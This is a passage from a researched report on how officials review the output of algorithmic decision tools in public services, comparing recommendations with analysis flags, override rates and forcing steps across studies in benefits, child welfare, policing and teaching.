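Only the four figures for biased instructions differ from 1 by more than chance would easily explain. Despite their medical training, clinicians who showed no bias on their own followed a biased instruction much as the non-experts did.

The difference between instructions and flags is less certain than it appears in the table, because one result can be statistically significant and another not even when the two are similar. In a rough calculation from the published confidence intervals, the effects of biased instructions and biased flags differed clearly for religion (p of about 0.03 for clinicians and 0.003 for non-experts), but the difference for race could be due to chance (p of about 0.25 and 0.07).

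The flags also may not have made anyone think harder. An instruction to call the police roughly tripled the odds that participants would do so, whereas a biased flag had no detectable effect. But non-experts hardly responded to the unbiased flags either (odds ratio 1.18, 95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.73). They may have ignored flags altogether, which protects people from a bad model but also loses the benefit of a good one.

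Clinicians came closer to what an agency would want, giving some weight to unbiased flags (odds ratio 1.57) and none to biased ones. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model called for the police so often that clinicians found it unreasonable. If so, a subtler bias might have influenced them. The experiment measured whether participants treated groups of men equally, but not whether they made the right choice for each man.

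For benefits decisions, a bigger limit is that these flags described a risk, which makes them predictions rather than analysis flags in the terms used above. "Risk of violence" is about the man on the phone, while an analysis flag such as "no finding on the treating doctor's evidence" is about the official's own draft. Both leave the last step to her, so the experiment supports analysis flags by analogy, but it can't show whether she would act on one.

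### Has anyone repeated it?

The result for instructions has better support than the result for flags, which appears to have no published replication. *No Thoughts Just AI*, a 2025 hiring experiment, tested how racially biased AI recommendations affect people's choices. It had 528 participants, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). With neutral advice or none, participants chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. When the advice was severely biased, they picked the candidates it favored about 90% of the time.

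Flags may not prevent all the harm from a biased model. In Nadis (2022), *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions*, Adam, who worked on the emergency experiment, describes the harm as limited, "though not necessarily eliminated", by different framing.

An agency would learn most from a trial in which some of its own officials decide cases with a recommendation and others decide the same cases with an analysis flag. None of the agency studies described so far made that comparison. Kentucky's judges received a recommendation on top of a score, and Colorado's adjudicators worked with a list of topics or with no tool. Until an agency runs such a trial, the case for using either design in government depends on experiments with other people doing other tasks.

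### Questions in place of answers

Several of those experiments tested tools that hold back the answer and help people reach their own. One approach turns the software's analysis into a question. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) had 204 people judge whether statements on divisive social topics were logically valid. Participants who received questions spotted flawed statements better than those who received explanations or no feedback. MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking* adds that questions made people more eager to check other sources.

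But the system that gave the explanations was always correct, so the experiment shows that questions can help people find flaws in an argument, not whether they help people find flaws in the software. A question based on a misreading ("How does seven hours of sitting fit with his claim?") could mislead the official as much as a mistaken recommendation would. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a design guidance page that cites this experiment, warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and should be tested with the system's actual users.

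### Evidence for and against

Tim Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Queensland, proposed a more ambitious alternative called "evaluative AI" in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). The tool may rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones, but the person chooses which option to examine, and the tool presents the evidence for and against it. In the driver's case, an official could choose "can do seated work" and see the hospital notes on one side and the doctor's letter on the other.

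Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in *Towards the New XAI*. They asked 302 people to place twelve houses in a low, medium or high price band. One group saw the model's answer with the evidence behind it. Another saw that evidence but not the answer, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three bands. By design, the model was wrong about half of the houses, and participants didn't know this.

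| What participants saw | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Disagreed with the model when it was right |
|---|---:|---:|
| Answer and its evidence | 74% | 18% |
| Evidence for the hidden answer | 54% | 41% |
| Evidence for and against every band | 53% | 24% |

People shown evidence for every band made the best-calibrated judgements and took no longer than the other groups, about 18 minutes for the whole task. People shown the evidence for the answer but not the answer itself did much worse, mostly because they rejected good advice. In a follow-up with 95 other participants, people who saw that display often relied instead on the plain facts about the house, apparently because they couldn't tell what the evidence was supposed to support. An agency may get the same result if it deletes the word "deny" from a screen but leaves the reasons.

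Showing evidence for every option can still mislead people. For one house, the evidence strongly supported the wrong band, and every participant who had that display chose it. In the driver's case, a line reading "for seated work: doctor reports 7 hours" would be as harmful as the recommendation unless the official opened the letter.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) reports a less encouraging result. In the study, 375 participants in Germany estimated how likely each of four people was to earn more than the median income, based on 20 facts about each person, such as age and education. One group had no help, a second saw the model's estimate, a third saw evidence for and against, and a fourth saw both the estimate and the evidence. A fifth group could open the evidence with two buttons, which is closest to Miller's proposal.

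Accuracy didn't differ significantly among the five groups (p = 0.154), and the group with the buttons had the worst average score. Its members took about 52 seconds per estimate, compared with 41 for people who saw only the model's estimate. Only 63% of them opened the evidence in every round. When asked afterwards how they had decided, they mentioned 1.6 facts on average, while people without help mentioned 3.1. Free-text answers are a crude measure of thinking, but there is no sign in them that the evidence led people to analyze more for themselves.

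The buttons alone can't explain why these results differ from the house-price experiment, because people who saw the evidence automatically didn't do significantly better either. A likelier reason is that this model was right about 15 of the 20 people in the sample, so there was less to gain from resisting it.

### Extending the official's own reasoning

A tool can also wait until the person has written down a plan and then comment on it, which is closer to flagging a draft decision. Reicherts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, built two versions of an assistant for a simulated investment task. One recommended funds to buy, while the other asked for the user's plan and reasons, then inserted comments on points the user might have overlooked. All 21 participants used both versions, in random order.

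Commenting on a plan took twice as long, 17.5 minutes on average compared with 8.6. Nearly all of the difference was the 8.4 minutes participants spent writing down their reasons. An official who already has to write reasons may therefore lose little time, but one who now decides by ticking a box would notice the full increase.

The benefits were small and mixed. Participants spread their money across slightly more countries after receiving comments, but balanced it slightly better across industries after receiving recommendations. More felt confident with recommendations (86% compared with 67%), but fewer were satisfied after seeing how their investments turned out (43% compared with 67%). Eleven preferred the recommendations and ten the comments. One participant said he had followed the recommendations "without thinking too much about it", while another found the comments too general to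 act on. Reicherts and colleagues studied only 21 people and ran no statistical tests, so they can't establish that either version led to better decisions. They also didn't plant errors to see whether participants would catch them.

A study of airline pilots is useful here because it involved professionals. The pilots relied less on wrong output when a tool kept them informed throughout, for instance by highlighting problems at nearby airports, than when it recommended an airport. They decided fastest with both kinds of support, so the two can sometimes work together.

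Timing affects all of these designs. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) argues that early support can anchor people to the software's answer, while late support arrives after they have settled on their own. It recommends offering support when someone has a rough idea but is still weighing the pros and cons. For the driver's claim, that would mean showing the flag when the official starts to write about his capacity for work, before she drafts the denial.

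### What it costs to withhold an answer

If a tool is more accurate than the officials who use it, hiding its answer will cost some correct decisions. The house-price experiment allows a rough estimate of how many. Compared with the answer, evidence for every band reduced agreement with wrong outputs by about 21 percentage points, but it increased disagreement with right ones by about 7. If *e* is again the share of cases the tool gets wrong, the evidence display leads to fewer mistakes only if

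0.21*e* > 0.07(1 − *e*)

Based on the unrounded figures, the two designs lead to the same number of mistakes when the tool is wrong in about 24% of cases. In the experiment, the tool was wrong in 50% of cases, which favored the evidence display. If it had been wrong in 10%, the same rates would have produced about 273 mistakes per 1,000 cases with the evidence display and 234 with the answer.

This break-even point is only a rough guide. People would probably trust a tool more after seeing that it was usually right, which would change both rates. The calculation also counts everyone who disagreed with a wrong output as correct, although some may have picked the other wrong band. That would make the evidence display look better than it was, so the real break-even error rate may be higher than 24%. Still, the estimate fits the income experiment, where the model was wrong in a quarter of cases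 and neither display did clearly better.

Using flags for every decision means accepting some wrongful denials that a good recommendation would have prevented. This is uncomfortable for anyone worried about automation bias, but claimants don't benefit from their adjudicator's independence if it makes her decisions worse.

An agency often doesn't know whether its tool is more accurate than its officials. Later events rarely settle who was right about a disability claim, so "accurate" may mean only that the tool agrees with past officials, even where they habitually skipped steps. An average can also hide poor accuracy in the cases that matter most. A tool that is right in 95% of all claims might be right in only 60% of those with a poor scan or an unusual medical history, which is well below the break-even point.

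Some tools that raise flags don't produce a recommended answer at all. SSA's Insight is one of them, so its use of flags rather than recommendations leads to fewer correct decisions only if the agency could have built a tool that made accurate recommendations.

Relying on answers may also weaken people's own skills over time. MIT Media Lab's *Your brain on AI* describes a study in which 67 people judged news items over four weeks. They were 21% more accurate at telling fake news from real with a chatbot's help, but by the fourth week they were 15% worse without it than they had been at the start. Officials who lose skill in this way will be weaker reviewers when the tool fails. But recommendations needn't have this effect. According to *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), people's own skills improved more when the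 software explained how its reasoning differed from a likely human answer than when it explained only its own reasoning, with no loss of accuracy.

### Flags that push one way

When SSA's hearing offices first required Insight only on grants, neutral flags could have pushed results toward denial. Suppose officials draft 500 grants and 500 denials, and 100 drafts in each group omit a required piece of analysis. The tool finds 70% of omissions, and repairing one changes the result 30% of the time. If the agency runs the tool on everything, 21 grants become denials and 21 denials become grants. If it runs the tool only on grants, 21 people lose their benefits and nobody gains any. Those 21 changes may all be correct, but another 21 people stay wrongly denied because the agency never checked their decisions.

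Flags that appear only on grants push officials toward denial more strongly when they take effort to clear. If clearing a flag takes ten minutes, an official with a full queue learns that denials are quicker. She may then deny more claims even though nobody told her to, and the record will contain no recommendation that a claimant's lawyer could challenge.

Even when the tool runs on every draft, the choice of checks can favor one side. In the hiring example that Nadis reports, Adam suggests replacing "reject this applicant" with a flag for "possible lack of experience", which leaves the employer more room to disagree. But if the tool has no flag for experience that the employer overlooked, it can only count against applicants. The flag in the driver's case favors him, because it points to a doctor's letter that supports him. A balanced tool would also flag a draft decision in his favor that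 ignored a hospital note saying he could sit all day.

Tools that mix recommendations and flags can reveal an answer that the agency meant to withhold. Suppose a tool recommends "grant" for strong claims and shows only analysis flags on the rest, never "deny". Officials will soon work out that the software rated any claim without a "grant" as weaker. To avoid this, the agency could choose between a recommendation and flags by type of claim, such as undisputed layoffs and disputed dismissals, rather than by the software's assessment of the claimant.

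One-sided flags can be reasonable, as can reviewing only denials. But using them is a policy choice about whose mistakes to correct, so the agency should announce and defend that choice, just as it should for a risk threshold. It should also publish the list of checks and how many grants and denials each one changes.

### A table for choosing

An agency should first compare the tool's accuracy with that of the officials who will use it, on the kind of case they will use it for. If nobody has measured this, a recommendation is hard to justify, even if staff are very short of time.

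The choice also depends on whether the case file contains the fact behind the output. If it does, a link to the right page makes either design safer. If it doesn't, the official is expected to trust a recommendation without being able to check it. An analysis flag can at least show what is missing. In Michigan, "no weekly wage records" would have been a useful message.

Skill is a harder criterion to apply because the evidence is mixed. Clinicians gave some weight to good risk flags and non-experts gave almost none, which suggests that people need experience to use a flag. Yet the two Colorado adjudicators who seemed to gain most from suggested topics had been writing weaker questions than their colleagues. Perhaps flags work best for people who know the rules but sometimes skip a step. Someone who can't judge a doctor's letter even after opening it needs training or help from a senior colleague,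 and would also struggle to catch a wrong recommendation.

If tests show that the tool is reliable, a recommendation to pay might suit an undisputed unemployment claim during a surge, because the facts are on file, a mistake can usually be corrected, and delay hurts the claimant. A flag suits the driver's claim, because the evidence needs weighing and a wrongful denial could cost him years of income.

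| What to consider | Favours a recommendation | Favours an analysis flag |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the tool | Clearly better than the officials on this kind of case, in a test with known answers | Similar to the officials, worse, or unmeasured |
| Whether the file lets an official verify the output | The deciding facts are on file and the screen links to them | Evidence needs weighing, or a necessary record is missing |
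| Cost of each error | Errors in the recommended direction are cheap and reversible, and delay is harmful | An error in either direction is serious or hard to undo |
| Time per case | A few minutes, provided the tool has passed the accuracy test | Enough to open the evidence and write a finding |
| Skill of the official | Able to recognise an unusual case and willing to override | Able to judge the evidence but liable to skip a step |

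## Whether reviewers pay attention

Recommendations and analysis flags are useless if nobody reads them. An agency needs to know whether reviewers look at the output, whether it ever changes their decisions, and whether those changes are improvements.

Each question needs different evidence. Interviews and recordings of meetings can show whether officials look at the output. To find out whether the output changes decisions, researchers have to compare similar cases decided with and without it. To find out whether a change is an improvement, they also need to know the right answer, either from having planted the error themselves or from following what happened to people afterwards.

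### A sentencing tool that judges ignored

In July 2020, Pennsylvania's criminal courts began using the Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument, which estimates how likely a defendant is to be convicted again. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 judges, along with probation officers and staff of the state's sentencing commission, to learn what judges did with it.

The tool calculates a score from 0 to 18, but judges never see it. If the score is low or high, a box on the sentencing form reads "Additional Information", which suggests that the judge order a report on the defendant's background. Otherwise the box reads "NA". Although the notice depends on a risk score, it works much like an analysis flag, since it points to missing evidence and leaves the choice of sentence to the judge.

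Only two of the 15 judges regularly consulted the tool, and neither could remember it affecting a decision. Several asked Pruss to show them where on the form the notice appeared. One couldn't believe that the county had such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview. The commission had planned six months of training, but the pandemic disrupted its information campaign.

Distrust of algorithms was a secondary reason. Most of the judges supported using risk assessment at some stage of a criminal case, and many wanted more data. But they already had settled habits about background reports. Some ordered one for every trial case and others almost never did. Nearly half found the reports unhelpful, often because they could get the same information by talking to the defendant. A report could also take 60 days or more, and a low-risk defendant might have to spend that time in jail.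 So even a judge who read the notice carefully could have good reasons to ignore it.

Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached agreed to take part. They probably knew more about such tools than their colleagues, so neglect may be even more common among the rest. Interviews can't show exactly what judges do in court, but the sentencing commission's data also show no corresponding change in how often judges ordered reports.

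### Scores that child welfare teams explained away

Officials can also look at a tool's output and then decide as they would have without it. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses recordings of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, in which teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of suspected maltreatment and decided which to investigate. For a randomly chosen subset of the reports, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years.

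These teams were careful. They spent about 12 minutes on the average report, including about three on the family's history and four and a half on the new allegation, though some reports took one minute and others 40. The county told them to look at the score only after they had discussed the case and reached a first assessment.

When a score matched a team's view, the team said so and moved on. Eiermann and colleagues never saw anyone question such a score. Teams mostly disregarded scores in the middle of the range. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me".

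A middling score was more informative than that worker thought. The screen also showed how often the authorities removed children with each score, from under 5% for scores below 9 to 35% for a score of 20. A team could have decided what level of risk justified an investigation and compared the percentage with that level. But the teams discussed only the score, and 12 out of 20 sounds inconclusive without the percentage.

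When the workers disagreed with a score, they usually looked for a fault in the tool. They said it relied too much on old history, gave too much weight to factors such as alcohol, or lacked context. Some objections were sound. For example, the tool didn't use the new allegation, so it couldn't account for an injury described there. Others were mistaken. Workers expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, but the tool didn't use them. Someone who doesn't know what a tool takes into account will struggle to tell good reasons for overriding it from bad ones.

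High scores changed only two decisions. In one, a score of 16 led a team to reconsider unexplained cuts on a child. In the other, a score of 20 led a team to contact colleagues who were already reviewing the family. Overall, the score was not significantly associated with the decision to investigate (p = 0.72).

The recordings come from one county soon after it introduced the tool, and the workers knew that researchers would study them. The recordings are good evidence that these teams looked at the scores and rarely changed their minds. They can't show whether the teams were right to keep their original judgments, because the transcripts end before anyone knows what happened to the child.

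### Trials that followed the children

Two randomised trials did follow what happened next. One, *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), studied a similar tool from the same developers in another county. Across 4,681 observations, teams could consult the score for some families but not for others. When they could, they consulted it in at least 73% of decisions.

The tool didn't change the overall share of families investigated, and teams didn't investigate more of the children with high scores. But the share of children who later went to hospital with an injury was 6 percentage points lower when teams had access to the score, a fall of 29%. A broader index of harm, which included abuse and neglect recorded by doctors, improved by only 0.06 standard deviations. An agency that checked only whether its staff followed the scores might have missed these improvements and concluded that the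 tool was useless.

The notes that teams typed during their discussions suggest a reason. When teams had the score, they paid more attention to what was new in the report, to all the children it mentioned, and to which adult had custody. Grimon and Mills think the score summarised the family's history, which freed workers to concentrate on what it left out. The gains were largest for complicated reports. This explanation is less certain than the result, but it shows how a reviewer could use a tool well without following its apparent recommendation.

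The Douglas County scores may have had so little influence because teams opened them after their discussion, too late for the scores to direct their attention to anything else.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) found that access to a score did change which children received help. The trial covered 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw the score arranged more services and foster-care placements for the children at highest predicted risk, and decisions about lower-risk children changed little. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and there was no evidence that racial disparities grew.

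These are the most encouraging results for human review in government. However, both trials compared officials who had a score with officials who had none. Grimon and Mills also estimated how the algorithm might have performed alone. The teams compared favourably, but the estimates of harm were imprecise.

### What a 95% acceptance rate can't show

Most agencies have no such trial and must rely on override rates. The best-known case is VioGén, which Spanish police use to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported abuse by a partner will be abused again. An officer completes a questionnaire, the software produces a risk level, and women with higher levels get more protection, such as patrols near their home. Officers may change the level, but they accept it about 95% of the time, according to officials cited in The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed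 her* (2024).

Clerks in Poland reportedly overrode software even less often. From 2014 to 2019, a program sorted unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get, and clerks changed fewer than 1% of its results.

AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports critics' complaints that few officers have training in gender-based violence and that some of those without it rely on the software blindly. The article in The Star adds that a judicial review of 98 killings found the software had rated 55 of the victims at negligible or low risk.

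Those 55 deaths don't show how carefully officers reviewed the ratings. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that about 85% of more than 100,000 active cases were rated as little risk. When most women receive a low rating, many of those killed will have had one too, even if the ratings are informative. To show that officers were inattentive, an investigator would have to find evidence in the files that should have led officers to raise the rating.

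The 95% acceptance rate is fairly solid. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an external audit, gives the same number. According to the AI Incident Database, Spain's interior ministry dismissed the audit because it relied on only 31 interviews, compared with more than five million risk assessments. That is a fair criticism of what the audit concluded from the interviews, but officials themselves confirmed the acceptance rate.

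The difficulty is in interpreting it. Suppose reviewers override 50 of a tool's 1,000 outputs, so that they accept 95%. All of these situations are possible:

| Errors the tool made | Errors reviewers corrected | Correct outputs they wrongly changed | Errors after review |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 50 | 0 | 150 |
| 20 | 5 | 45 | 60 |

In the top row, the reviewers are perfect. In the middle row, they miss three-quarters of a bad tool's errors. In the bottom row, the tool is very good and the reviewers triple the number of errors. The override rate is the same in all three rows, so a low rate doesn't prove that reviewers are inattentive or that the tool is good.

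Officials can agree with a tool without having seen its output. A Pennsylvania judge who orders a background report in every trial case will appear to follow the "Additional Information" notice every time, even if she doesn't know where it is on the form.

### Harsh marks and lenient marks

Researchers can avoid this problem by planting errors, because they then know which outputs a reviewer should have changed. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), 1,339 teachers in Greece each marked one exercise. Each teacher saw a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong, and a checklist showing which of the student's five answers were correct. The suggestion was too harsh if four answers were correct, since the fair mark was then 8, and too lenient if only one was correct, since the fair mark was then 2.

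At random, the researchers attributed the suggested mark to a colleague or to an AI system. They then measured how far the teacher's own mark was from the fair one:

| Suggested mark | Average gap, "colleague" | Average gap, "AI" |
|---|---:|---:|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

For harsh marks, the AI label increased the gap by 0.20 points, or about 14%. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, such as subject, county and experience, Goulas and colleagues estimate the increase at 0.30 points, or 22% (95% confidence interval about 8% to 36%). For lenient marks, the label made no significant difference.

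This asymmetry matters to a benefits agency because a mark that is too harsh resembles a wrongful denial. If officials behave like these teachers, they will be slower to correct overly strict software than to correct an overly strict colleague.

The label's effect is small, though, compared with the error that remained under either label. The suggestion was three points off, and teachers who were shown it as a colleague's harsh mark still finished about 1.4 points from the fair one, despite having a checklist that showed the right answer. Some of them may have thought the work deserved a different mark. There was no group of teachers who saw no suggestion, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from seeing the suggested 5.

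In Dolan (2026), *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, Megalokonomou says that teachers rated the AI as less fair, less competent and less accountable than a colleague, yet "distrust didn't make them more vigilant". The researchers suggest that teachers took harshness as a sign of competence. That is plausible but poorly supported, because teachers gave these ratings after marking, and even when the grading was harsh, they rated the AI's ability lower on average than a colleague's.

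### Checking figures from an AI

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested several review conditions at once. They asked 2,784 people in the United States, recruited online, to check whether an AI had correctly copied greenhouse gas emissions figures from company reports. The researchers had actually written the AI's answers. Each person checked ten tables. Only the last seven counted towards the results, and four of those contained an error.

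| What the researchers varied | What happened |
|---|---|
| Whether people who marked a figure as wrong also had to type the right one | They marked fewer figures as wrong, so they missed more errors but spoiled fewer correct figures. Overall, they judged 68% of figures correctly, compared with 66% when they didn't have to type anything. |
| Whether the AI's first three answers were all right or all wrong | No meaningful difference in the next seven |
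| Whether the most accurate 10% would get a bonus of £0.75 | No meaningful difference |

The typing requirement made disagreeing slightly more work than agreeing. As one would expect, this discouraged both good and bad overrides, like the Home Office's reported rule about explaining rejections. The gain in accuracy disappeared when Beck and colleagues adjusted for people's characteristics and the time they took, so the extra effort mainly changed which errors remained.

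The bonus may have failed because it was small and few people could win it. It may also have failed because reviewers' main difficulty was understanding the rules, and more attention doesn't help much with that. People spotted 82% of errors such as a mixed-up digit, and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong year or category. But they caught only 31% of errors that they could recognise only by applying the rules on the screen. Only 21% of people accepted one figure that was correct under a technical rule.

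The time people took was a poor guide to how well they checked. They spent an average of 54 seconds when the AI was wrong and 55 when it was right, and about 55 seconds whether their own answer was right or wrong. An agency that monitors only how long a file stays open could easily mistake a confused reviewer for a careful one.

Attitudes to AI predicted people's performance better than age or sex did. A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered questions about AI. Those with a less favourable view of it were more accurate because they missed fewer errors, although they also rejected more correct figures. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, people who accepted more of a biased AI's advice likewise tended to trust AI more in health care.

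Agencies shouldn't take this as a reason to recruit sceptics. More than half of the scored figures were wrong, so suspicion was usually justified. If a tool is wrong in 5% of cases, the same suspicion will be misplaced 19 times out of 20.

### Good and bad advice about food stamps

People who know the field can still have trouble. For *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for benefits, and asked them 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the federal food-stamp programme. Of the caseworkers, 31 worked alone and 94 saw suggestions from what appeared to be a chatbot. The researchers varied the share of correct suggestions from 53% to 100%.

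Caseworkers without chatbot suggestions answered 49% of the questions correctly. Their accuracy rose to 57% with the worst chatbots (53–73% accurate), 73% with better ones (80–93%) and 76% with the best (96–100%). Even with the best chatbots, caseworkers got about a quarter of the questions wrong, far more than if they had copied the chatbots' answers.

The averages conceal the harm from wrong suggestions. For the 35 questions that sometimes came with one, accuracy was:

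| Question | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 19% |

Wrong suggestions reduced caseworkers' accuracy most on easy questions. Most caseworkers would have answered these correctly on their own, but fewer than a third did after seeing a wrong suggestion. The size of this drop is uncertain because it is based on only four easy questions. Gosciak and colleagues also sorted questions by how well the unaided group had done, so some may have looked easier than they were by chance.

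Caseworkers turned about 19% of the chatbot's wrong suggestions into right answers (*c*) and answered wrongly after about 27% of its right ones (*f*). Under the earlier formula, these rates roughly imply that caseworkers would outperform the chatbot's unreviewed answers only if it was wrong more than about 59% of the time. These questions were unusually hard, so the 59% figure doesn't apply to ordinary work, but the chatbot would still have to be wrong very often before such a review improved its answers.

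The caseworkers said they followed about 70% of the chatbot's suggestions, and the share didn't change noticeably with the chatbot's quality. Their impressions of its accuracy barely correlated with its real accuracy (0.04). They apparently couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one, so they trusted the bad one too much and the good one too little.

The conditions explain part of this. The researchers had asked the caseworkers not to use Google or other tools, so they couldn't look up a rule when in doubt. About 37% also failed a demanding attention check. The median time per question was 37 seconds with suggestions and 38 without. An official who had the policy manual and time to consult it would probably catch more errors.

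### Why attention falls as tools improve

The Greek teachers, the people checking emissions figures, and the caseworkers with the weaker chatbots all encountered errors far more often than they would with a tool that an agency had tested and approved. They probably caught a larger share of those errors than they would in an office, because people miss more errors when errors are rare.

Psychologists have found that people doing visual searches, such as baggage screening, miss more targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. After answering "nothing here" to many images in a row, people become quick to give the same answer again.

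Reviewers also have a rational reason to put in less effort. Suppose a reviewer takes five minutes to check an output and catches 60% of errors. If the tool errs in 5% of cases, she spends nearly three hours checking for each error she catches. If a better version errs in 0.5% of cases, she spends about 28 hours. An official with a backlog will eventually decide, perhaps correctly, that her time is better spent elsewhere.

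In a 2022 working paper, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested whether reviewers pay less attention when the AI is better. He hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 CVs and varied the quality of the AI that some of them used. Recruiters with the better AI judged applicants less accurately than those with the worse one. They also spent less time on the CVs and were more likely to accept the AI's choice automatically.

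A newer experiment supports part of this account. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found that people doing an online fact-checking task put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. But they gave its predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated how good their own information was. So a reviewer can put in less effort because of a tool and still underuse its predictions.

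Two results don't fit neatly with the idea that attention falls as tools improve. In the emissions experiment, people were no less careful after the first three answers were correct, and the food-stamp caseworkers followed good and bad chatbots about equally often. But three correct answers are hardly enough to make anyone complacent, and the caseworkers didn't notice how good their chatbot was. The evidence for the idea is therefore only suggestive. Officials may use the same tool for years, and the slow decline in attention that should worry agencies most is the hardest to reproduce in an experiment lasting less than an hour.

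Better software can still be worth having even if reviewers pay less attention. Suppose a tool errs in 5% of cases and reviewers catch 60% of the errors, which leaves 2% of cases wrong. If an improved version errs in 3% of cases but reviewers catch only 20% of the errors, 2.4% of cases are wrong, which is worse than before. But if the new version errs in only 1% of cases, the agency is better off even if reviewers catch nothing. (These figures leave out correct outputs that reviewers wrongly change.) Moderate improvements are therefore the risky ones, because reviewers relax while their checks are still needed.

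### Ignoring some tools and deferring to others

Pennsylvania's judges ignored their tool, Douglas County's teams questioned theirs, and Spanish police nearly always accept theirs. No study has varied all the likely causes among the same officials, so explanations must rely on comparing studies that differ in many other ways. Still, a few conditions seem to explain much of the difference.

A full queue encourages an official to accept an algorithm's output when that lets her close the file, and to ignore it when following it creates work. For judges in Pennsylvania, following the notice meant a report that could take two months. The typing requirement in the emissions experiment shows that even a few seconds of extra work can change what people do.

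Fear of blame can also lead reviewers to follow a tool or to depart from it, as the bail studies suggest. In Douglas County, the two decisions that changed both moved towards doing more to protect the child, and one team worried that a supervisor would overturn its decision not to investigate "because of the score". Two cases are weak evidence, but the larger trial there also suggested that workers who could see the scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases.

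Officials probably treat an output differently depending mostly on whether it matches what they already believe. The Douglas County teams checked scores that contradicted their own judgment and accepted scores that agreed with it. If the team and the tool might be making the same mistake, the scores that agree need more checking than the ones that don't.

Agreement can also make people too confident. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew.

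The second mistake can inflate a reviewer's estimate. A caseworker might start with even odds that a child is in danger, then raise her estimate to two in three because of the family's long history with the agency. A tool that uses only the same history also gives two in three. If she treats the tool's estimate as separate evidence, she doubles the odds from 2:1 to 4:1, and her estimate rises to 80%. It should stay at 67%, because she had already taken the history into account.

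When an official sees the algorithm's output affects whether she has already formed her own view. The Douglas County teams had talked for about ten minutes before they opened the score, so they defended a view they already held. The Greek teachers and the Los Angeles caseworkers saw the suggestion before answering, and it led many of them towards a wrong answer. The tasks were too different to show that timing caused the difference, but the results fit the earlier warning about the timing of support.

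Professional experience offers reviewers only limited protection against an algorithm's errors. Among the Greek teachers, deference to harsh AI marks was clearest in those who were younger, had higher degrees or felt confident with technology, though the differences between groups were uncertain. The Los Angeles caseworkers' years of experience were only weakly associated with their accuracy. Digital Health Insights reports an experiment in which doctors seemed no better at spotting an AI's classification errors than lay people had been in an earlier experiment. Experienced officials may also be quicker to dismiss a tool. Several Pennsylvania judges thought their tool might help younger colleagues but didn't think they needed it themselves.

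Knowledge of the particular tool may matter more. In Grimon and Mills's trial, workers knew what the algorithm included and left out, and they had helped to design it. In Douglas County, some workers admitted that they hadn't read the training materials or didn't know which records the score used. A worker who knows that a score leaves out today's phone call can look in the call for what the score lacks, rather than only deciding how much to trust the score.

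## Adding further checks to the review

Telling reviewers to be careful achieves little, because people keep deferring to software even when told to verify its output. An agency can do more by adding steps to the review. Some steps make the reviewer think before accepting an output, and others give someone else a chance to catch what the reviewer missed. All of them take staff time, and any of them can become a formality.

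### A judgement before the output

A forcing step makes the reviewer think before accepting the tool's output. For example, the official might have to read the file and record a provisional judgement before seeing the tool's answer. In the delivery driver's case, the doctor wrote that the driver could sit for 2 hours, but the software read it as 7. An official who sees "deny" first has no particular reason to open page 212, but one who has already read the letter and entered "grant" will want to know why the tool's answer is "deny".

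Hospitals already used checklists and pauses before a diagnosis to make clinicians stop and think. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this idea with AI advice. In the study, 199 people recruited online looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute. A simulated AI made suggestions and explained them, but it misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some people saw the suggestion immediately. Others either had to give their own answer first and could then revise it, had to wait 30 seconds, or had to click a button to see the suggestion.

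| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing step |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Rated the system as complex (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

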